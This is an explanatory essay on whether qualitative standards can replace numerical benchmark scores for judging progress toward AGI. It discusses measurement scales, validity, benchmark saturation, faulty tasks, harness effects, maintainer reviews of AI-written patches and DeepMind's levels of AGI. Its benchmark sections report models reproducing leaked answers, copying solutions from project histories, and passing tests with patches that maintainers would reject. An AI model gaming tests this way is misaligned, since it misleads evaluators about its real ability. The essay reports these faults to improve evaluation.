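# Can qualitative standards replace numerical scores for judging progress toward AGI?

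## Scores, levels and worded standards

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and competence of human thought. People define it differently, which causes much of the disagreement about how near it is. Researchers, companies and governments judge progress toward AGI partly by test scores and partly by written descriptions, such as "matches a skilled adult at most cognitive tasks". Whether descriptions could replace scores depends on how each helps people make decisions.

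In September 2026, the results for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, included 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects). An official advising a minister could not tell from these scores how close the model was to AGI, because there is no agreed way to convert them. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which collects these figures, says that the field has no generally accepted empirical test and that the executives who announced AGI's arrival that month named no definition or threshold. By October, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, was saying AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

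### Where the judgement goes in

A capability score is a number computed by a stated rule from a system's results on a fixed set of tasks. A qualitative standard describes in words what a system must be able to do, and people judge whether the system meets it. If someone arranges several such standards in order, each one is a level, and the wording of its requirements is its descriptor. Google DeepMind's AGI levels, for instance, range from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reported in 2024.

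In practice, numerical scores and worded standards mix. Suppose a small firm wants to know whether an AI system can keep its books. It could set a test of 200 exercises, and the system might get 172 right, or 86%. That score depends on judgments about what to test and how to mark it. Someone decided to include bank reconciliations but not a client with unsorted receipts, to give no credit for a correct total in the wrong category, and to set the pass mark at 80%. The firm could instead write the standard "keeps a small firm's books as well as a bookkeeper with three years' experience". When a reviewer opens a month of ledgers to apply it, one of the first things she does is count the mistakes and ask how many such a bookkeeper would make.

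Builders of AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) face the same choices as the firm, on a larger scale. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists some of them: which capability to target, how to turn it into tasks, how to adapt the items for AI systems, and which metric to use. Even after these choices are made, scores can vary with the testing conditions, and someone has to decide which score matters. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, gave Astra 62.7% with its standard harness (software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test) and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests.

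Both scores and worded standards depend on judgement. People make most of the judgements behind a score before the test, and the scoring rule then applies them to every system alike. With a worded standard, people judge each case afresh, so they can take the shoebox into account but may also be inconsistent.

One way to apply a standard is holistic judgement, in which a rater weighs all the evidence together and gives one overall verdict. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, did this in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He took AGI to mean an AI on a par with most human experts at most intellectual work that people do on a computer, then gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several hard tasks. It wrote six games for a tiny light-up keyboard, planned a business, rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 and wrote a 182-page economics paper that he thought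 unpublishable as it stood. His verdict was "almost". Mollick is frank about the failures, but readers can't tell from the post how heavily he weighed the unpublishable paper against the games, so someone who disagrees with "almost" may not know which part of the judgement to dispute.

In a criterion-based judgement, the rater gives a separate verdict on each listed criterion, then either combines the verdicts or leaves them separate. The AGI Society left them separate in a table that assesses Astra against a series of proposed tests of general intelligence. The result is close to a capability profile, which lists results by ability without merging them into one number. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage instead proposed combining the verdicts on ten very different tasks, and said that success at eight or more would be strong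 evidence for the "G" in AGI. Their tally is a capability score because anyone can compute it from fixed tasks by a stated rule, although deciding whether a system has completed a task may take a good deal of judgement.

### Order and distance

Levels usually carry numbers, and people are tempted to do arithmetic with them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) worked out when they may. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and classified scales by which changes to the numerals leave the scale intact.

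An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, ranks things without showing how far apart they are. Relabelling the ranks loses no information as long as the order stays the same. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal differences in number also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Only conversions of the form x′ = ax + b, with a above zero, preserve this information. The conversion to Fahrenheit is one example (a = 1.8, b = 32). Because the zero point is a convention, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

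Average levels can rank systems differently depending on how the levels are numbered. Suppose raters place two systems on a five-level scale for each of three abilities. System A gets 2, 2 and 5, and system B gets 3, 3 and 4, so B has the higher average, 3.33 against 3. An ordinal scale allows the top level to be renumbered from 5 to 10, because 10 still comes after 4. A's average then rises to 4.67 and A leads, although neither system has changed. The medians remain 2 for A and 3 for B, which is why Stevens allowed medians on ordinal scales and reserved means for interval ones.

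He conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to useful results in practice, with an error that depends on how unequal the steps are. Some statisticians reject the whole scheme as a guide to analysis. Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who still used it had never dealt with the objections critics raised at the start. Whoever is right, a ranking that reverses when someone renames a level is a poor basis for a decision.

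Scores have the same problem. A score of 86% is a sound count of exercises but a shakier measure of bookkeeping ability, because a system may climb from 50% to 60% on easy exercises and need a much larger advance to get from 88% to 98%. Stevens's later table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal scales. It lists standard scores, which express a result as a distance from the group's average, as interval scales with a question mark. Replacing percentages with levels mainly sacrifices fineness of grading, because it was already doubtful that equal differences in score meant equal differences in ability.

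### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent assessments of the same thing agree. If two reviewers read the same ledgers and only one finds the system competent, the verdict is unreliable. Validity is how well an assessment supports the conclusion drawn from it. A bookkeeping test that covers only addition could give the same result a hundred times and still not justify letting the system keep the books.

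With AI, validity is harder to secure than reliability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. A benchmark becomes less reliable when its answer key contains errors or its questions leak into training data. But even a reliable benchmark is useful only if it shows whether the system can do mathematics, because users want the system for tasks such as filing their taxes or pricing their insurance.

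Mathematical ability in this sense is a construct, a trait that assessors can't observe directly and must infer from behaviour. For that reason, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) warns against thinking of benchmarks as rulers. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or none. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes what would count as evidence of validity. The tasks should cover the whole construct, not only the part that is easy to test. Results should correlate with an outside criterion, which for the bookkeeping system might be the number of errors an auditor finds a year later. They should also correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones, so the bookkeeping score should not rise and fall with the elegance of the system's prose.

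All of this applies to worded standards as much as to scores. Three reviewers may agree that a system "reasons like an expert" because all three were misled by its fluent writing, in which case their judgment is reliable but mistaken. If the verdict instead changes with the choice of reviewer, it can hardly support a firm conclusion about the system.

### What people have meant by AGI

AGI is a construct too, and its meaning has changed. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that people could use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human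 brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

The phrase came up again around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says he did not much love the phrase and heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He also has doubts about the words "general" and "intelligence", because he thinks no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

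The term AGI caught on among researchers who thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that it was an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's research. Since then, people have come to conflate generality with ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers the two independent. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. On this view, AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate.

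Of the definitions in use today, three matter most here, because they send an assessor to look for different things.

One is about cognitive breadth. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. It proposes testing systems on all of them and comparing the results with people's.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economic substitution, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An assessor would have to look at jobs and decide which work is valuable and what counts as most of it.

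One definition of AGI goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet. *Position* (2025) summarises it as the ability to accumulate and recombine skills, rather than high performance across many tasks. On this view, how much practice a system needs with something unfamiliar matters more than what it already knows. ARC Prize similarly says it aims to measure progress toward systems that acquire new skills efficiently, and it cautions that a top result on its benchmark does not in itself prove AGI.

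A system can meet one of these definitions and fail the other. One trained on records from every occupation might outperform people at most paid work but still need millions of examples to learn a new card game. It would satisfy OpenAI's definition and fail Chollet's. A system that learned quickly but did not yet know any accountancy or law would do the reverse. A report of "not yet AGI" is therefore of little use to the minister unless the assessor names the definition.

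### What "replace" could mean

The proposal that worded standards should replace scores is really three proposals, and they differ a great deal in ambition.

The most radical option is to stop collecting scores altogether. The firm sets no exercises, and an experienced bookkeeper works beside the system for a month and reports what she thinks. The assessment then depends entirely on the raters. This arrangement also may not last long, since the reviewer with the ledgers began by counting.

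A milder proposal is to keep producing scores but have a panel consider them alongside other evidence. The panel may overrule the scores, as an admissions committee may turn down the applicant with the best exam marks. It needs some guidance on when it may do so, because otherwise its members will tend to defer to the scores.

Under translation, people state the goal in words and then use scores to test whether a system has reached it. Public health works this way when a law requires drinking water to be safe and a chemist measures the lead in it. People use the worded goal to choose the test and the scores to judge each case, so the approach depends on validity, which is whether the test measures what the goal meant. Translation replaces little because it still relies on scores, so even a good argument for it is not an argument for abolishing scores.

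### What the verdict is for

The answer also depends on how the judgment will be used. Tracking how fast AI systems improve from year to year requires a scale with fine steps and methods that stay the same. Five broad levels may show no change for two years and then a jump, and because the distances between levels are unknown, they can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

The public can understand worded standards more easily than scores. Most readers can understand a sentence about which tasks a system does as well as an expert and where it falls short, whereas 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 means nothing to someone who has never heard of the benchmark or its harnesses. But words can be ambiguous. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

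Judging AGI is most demanding when a law, contract or company policy attaches consequences to the verdict. The judgment then requires a line, someone with the authority to say that a system has crossed it, and usually a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably not agree on the month or even the year. Such disagreement is tolerable in conversation but a serious problem in regulation. Mitchell told Scientific American that varying definitions could change how policies apply, and the computer scientist Pei Wang called it impossible to write one regulation that fits them all. Mollick's "almost" gave his newsletter's readers a fair idea of what the new model was like, but an official whose legal duties begin on the day AGI exists could not use it to tell whether they had begun.

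## What scores leave undecided

An official who can't act on Mollick's "almost" may prefer to choose a test, set a passing score and wait for a system to reach it. Since the summer of 2025, leading AI benchmarks have had several problems that undermine this approach. Models have reached the top of a test meant to last for years. Auditors have found faulty questions and leaked answers, one model has earned two very different scores on the same day, and engineers have rejected work that had passed its tests. Human judgement helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

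### When a test runs out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A single problem can take an expert weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When the test came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later raised the record to 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Fourteen months after the test's release, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%.

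A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their results no longer separate them. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, and Astra could have solved only about one more, so a far better mathematician would have scored almost the same. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers then checked.

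The usual remedy is a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had yet solved. To score, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), although it scores near the maximum on another mathematics test.

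Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that Erdős problems had already become an informal yardstick for AI, and several systems had each solved at least one. But these successes were hard to interpret because a list of them leaves out the failed attempts and what each attempt cost. Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to test every model on the same problems under the same conditions, so they turned the informal yardstick into a score.

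Replacing a test also breaks the record of progress. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined what happens when forecasters join an old benchmark to its successor. He fitted a line through the systems that had taken both:

g(new score) = α + β · g(old score) + ε

Here g is the scale on which the analyst expresses the scores, such as raw percentages or logarithms, and ε is the leftover error. If β is 1, the gaps between systems are the same size on the new test as on the old one, apart from that error. One of his cases was the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The research organisation METR has published two versions of it. Across seven systems, β was 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so the newer version spread the systems further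 apart.

In his other case, Costa compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. For the same six systems, β was 1.312 with raw percentages, 1.984 with logarithms and 0.976 with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A forecaster who joins the two tests therefore partly determines the result by choosing the units. With so few systems, Costa could reliably detect a stretch of about 25% but not one of 10%, which he estimates would require between 23 and 31 systems.

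Researchers can relate scores on two tests by running enough of the same models on both and fitting a line to the results, but they can't fit a line between two qualitative standards that word "skilled adult" differently.

A worded standard does avoid the ceiling. "Does research mathematics as well as a professional" means as much after Astra's 97.6% as before, and raters can turn to harder evidence when the old evidence stops being informative. But people tend to change what counts as meeting the standard. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seemingly only an intelligent being could pass, a machine passes it, and people decide that the task never required intelligence. Once computers played chess well, for example, people dismissed chess as tree search. A benchmark's publisher usually gives a changed test a new name or version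 number, but people can raise a worded standard while its wording stays the same.

### Broken questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. A program then runs tests the model has not seen, to check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the code still works.

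By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

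The 59.4% applies only to tasks that models had trouble with. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, which it called relatively low.

OpenAI also found that answers had leaked into training data. It had GPT-5 probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they could reproduce about the tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers. Leaked answers raise a score by letting a model pass without working out the solution, while bad tests lower it by failing correct work. A score of 80.9% could therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

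OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then audited this benchmark too. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced engineers, five per task, identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

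A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks fails 19.7%, so if at least 27.4% are broken, it must have passed at least about 56 broken ones. Some of those may have had tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix, one of the faults the auditors looked for. In others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

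FrontierMath had errors as well. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. These errors make the rise from 5% to 97.6% harder to interpret. If fatal errors were as common in Tier 4 as in the whole set, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about two-thirds on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was better than it looked. Part of the final increase may therefore have come from corrections to the test.

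Although these faults count against scores, the best argument for scores is that auditors could find the faults by opening the tasks, reading the tests and looking at the answers. OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, since it competes on these benchmarks, but anyone can look up the `get_annotation` task and see the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent check of every task in SWE-bench Pro, which found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable.

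Evaluators can also correct scores later. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in how it had graded one problem and re-graded models' answers from earlier runs, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Evaluators can even check a score for leaked answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 evaluation problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the other 20. Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference may be chance.

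A worded standard would avoid only some of these problems. An engineer who reads a patch will accept a sensible function under any name, so human review removes the crudest grading errors. It gives little protection against leaks, because unless the task is new, a reviewer usually can't tell whether the model worked out a fix or reproduced it. A panel that relies on published scores also inherits their errors. When Epoch corrects a problem, it can recalculate every result, but a panel that had called a model "not yet expert" would have to reconstruct how much weight it gave the old figure.

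### One model, two results

In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to explore and work out the rules and the goal before it can win. The score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, using two different harnesses. With the Standard harness, it carried forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations.

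ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting of the model's reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observed that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

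OpenAI had come across the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its researchers tracked it down. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize had read through 160 replays and reasoning traces from those two models to understand why they scored below 1%. That reading prompted OpenAI's researchers to look at Sol's attempts. Like ARC Prize, they saw a model that thought at length about every move without making progress.

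Then they noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. An observer who had only watched the replays could easily have concluded that the model was bad at learning. Close reading suggested that they should check the settings, but they needed two scored runs to show how much the settings mattered.

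Costa writes the general point as an equation. In a simplified form it is

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where Y is the score, θ is the model's ability, h is the particular version of the benchmark, p is the harness and prompting, r is the computing budget, j is the scoring procedure and ε is random error. He uses it only to keep track of what can vary and does not try to estimate θ. Still, it makes clear why a rise in Y need not mean a rise in ability. The comparison that spread most widely after Astra's release was 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and TNW, which had run it too, later pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses.

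ARC Prize now publishes both of Astra's results because it thinks they measure different things. One compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Critics could object that wiping a model's reasoning after every move is like testing a person with amnesia. But a general intelligence arguably ought to manage with its own notes, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games under the Standard conditions. More test runs won't settle which result is right, because the disagreement is about what counts as part of the system.

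ARC Prize, which built the test and knew its limits, did not call Astra an AGI despite the 99.9% score. With the adapter and maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which is impressive on a test of learning efficiency. But ARC Prize's written definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a near-perfect score on them is weak evidence of how well a model would do open-ended work.

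Judgments made under a worded standard depend on the harness as much as scores do. Anyone who tries a model in a chat app is also using a harness, usually without thinking about it, and two reviewers who disagree about a model may have used different products. Whether a system meets the standard "can run a project for a month" depends heavily on whether it keeps a memory. ARC Prize at least labels the conditions of each run, so other people can see what changed.

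### Passing the tests and doing the work

Even if the questions are sound, nothing has leaked and everyone agrees on the harness, a high score may not mean that the system does useful work. The evidence for using human judgement is strongest here.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) directly compared the two ways of marking. METR used 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not see the tests, passed all the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 of the tasks and found that none could be merged, that is, added to the project's code as it stood.

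Four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting problems and one had a fault in its core logic that the tests had missed. In one case, the agent wrote a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The function passed a thorough set of 26 tests and worked as the human version did, but it came with too few tests of its own and poor documentation, and it repeated checks unnecessarily. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The estimate across the passing attempts was 26 minutes, about a third of the time people had originally taken to do the tasks.

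The sample was tiny, the projects were unusually strict, and the reviewers worked at METR rather than on the projects. METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

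Some of these refusals were over style, but others were over patches that broke other code or failed to fix the bug. METR calculates a time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes from the automated tests, but only about 8 minutes from the maintainers' decisions.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much a yes-or-no verdict can vary even among people who know the subject. On average, though, they thought these patches were about 90% of the way to being acceptable. They seem to have found it easier to see that a patch was nearly right than to decide whether to accept it.

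METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human patches, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. Even then, the maintainers' figures were about 24 points below the automated ones. Without the human patches for comparison, readers would have mistaken the maintainers' strictness for a weakness in the models.

Defenders of automated scores can find some support in the same study. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks that better instructions might have removed many of the problems. The newest model dated from the autumn of 2025, so the study doesn't show how often maintainers would reject work from current systems. The tests overstated how good the models were, but they may still have been a fair guide to how fast the models were improving. The maintainers'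 acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores did, which suggests that the tests overstated the pace too. But METR considers this evidence weak, and the difference is barely distinguishable from noise when only the leading model of each period is counted.

This is the failure that a worded standard handles best, because "a maintainer would merge it" describes what people want to know. After its first audit, OpenAI also moved toward human judgement, pointing to GDPval as an example of an expensive approach that is becoming more necessary. In GDPval, professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers holistically. Both METR and GDPval still count the verdicts to produce a score, so human judgement replaces only the automatic marking.

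### A few long tasks, studied closely

Other researchers assess agents without numerical scores. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study of just two cases. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues call related studies of long, realistic tasks "open-world evaluations".

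The method avoids several of the faults above. Because the questions are unpublished, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers already, and no hidden test requires a particular function name. Readers also learn where the work went wrong. "The engineering was fine but the authors would not accept the research" is more useful to someone deciding whether to automate a laboratory than a score of 0 out of 2.

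But two cases can't yield a success rate or a trend, and a different pair of questions might have gone better. The original authors know the subject as well as anyone, but they had already answered these questions in their own way and may have preferred results that looked like theirs. METR's experience with the maintainers suggests checking how often the same judges would reject comparable work by people.

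*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests a simpler way to track change over time, which is to follow important milestones separately and put sample outputs from older and newer models side by side. Anyone can see which of two essays is better, but it is harder to tell how much better it is or whether the samples are typical.

### The evidence people accept for one another

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more general case for judgement in *Nature* in February 2026, arguing that we should judge machines on the kind of overall evidence that we accept for people. We decide that a new colleague is intelligent by talking to her, looking at what she has done and seeing how she deals with new problems. We don't need a complete battery of cognitive tests, and we don't change our minds because she plays chess badly. On this view, it is a double standard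 to refuse to call a machine intelligent until it has passed every test that anyone can devise.

The argument is right that failing a single test should not settle the question, but it is weaker on what the evidence supports. When someone judges a colleague from a few conversations, they infer the rest from what they know about other people. A person who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly learn a simple puzzle game, so nobody bothers to check. That inference has failed with machines. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, yet its first score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was 7.8%. The harness explained much of the low score, but apparently not all of it. With better settings, Sol reached 38.3% on the public games, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

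Leaked answers weaken the analogy further. When a job applicant fixes a difficult bug, the interviewer can usually assume he hadn't memorised the fix. The same patch from a model is weaker evidence of ability until someone has ruled out memorisation.

Chen and his co-authors could fairly answer that such gaps close. Within weeks of OpenAI's post about Sol, Astra was using fewer actions than the median human on nearly every level of the same games. As the gaps become rarer, it becomes safer to infer general ability from a few impressive performances. For now, a rater who wants to judge a machine as she would a colleague has to look for weaknesses she would never suspect in a person, and it took a benchmark to expose this one.

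## How DeepMind and others define levels of AGI

Two people who judge an AI system as they would a colleague may disagree because they have different colleagues in mind. In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a common scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They modeled it on the numbered levels of driving automation, which engineers and regulators both use to describe how much a car can do by itself.

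"Levels of AGI" starts from nine existing definitions of AGI or something close to it, and looks for what each one lacks. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, mostly shows how easy it is to fool people. Mustafa Suleyman's modern version, which gives an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million within months, measures only profit. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. That description doesn't specify which tasks or which people, and the paper's new scale has trouble with the same two questions.

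The researchers drew six principles from the nine cases. Assessors should judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI needs neither consciousness nor human-like thinking. Breadth counts only if the system also performs well. This was their answer to Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who saw generality as the key property of AGI. The tasks should be cognitive, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities, such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen, would make a system more general, but AGI doesn't require them.

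"Levels of AGI" credits a system with an ability once it shows that ability in a test, even if nobody has put the system to work, because laws and ethical concerns can keep a capable system from being used. It says tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even when the results are hard to mark automatically. It also says the scale should have several steps, so that people can discuss progress and risks before anyone reaches AGI.

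### Depth and breadth

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance (depth) is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth) is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. They define six levels of performance but only two categories of generality. "Narrow" means a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

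| Level | Performance | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
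| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 of every 100 people in the comparison group. That group depends on the task, so for writing in English it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the level's percentile on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be Expert at some tasks and Emerging at others. A later version of the paper renames the Virtuoso level "Exceptional".

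The researchers thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, but they matched OpenAI's economic definition to Virtuoso AGI, two levels higher. Two companies that agree on a system's level could therefore still announce AGI years apart.

### Where systems have stood

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models as Emerging AGI. The models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The researchers suggested that developers publish each model with its levels on different tasks, in effect a capability profile. Language models have since become strong at mathematics, as the FrontierMath results show.

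*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Allan Dafoe, is the closest any of the eight has come to a newer placement. It uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", even though its examples of their work include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel.

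Genewein and colleagues also changed the comparison group, perhaps unintentionally. They describe Competent AGI as roughly median human level, whereas the original definition requires the median level of skilled adults. The median adult can't program, so a system that writes almost any working program would surpass them, but matching the median programmer is much harder.

Legg himself now uses a simpler scale, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and superintelligence exceeds that range. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, which implies that he didn't think it had arrived yet.

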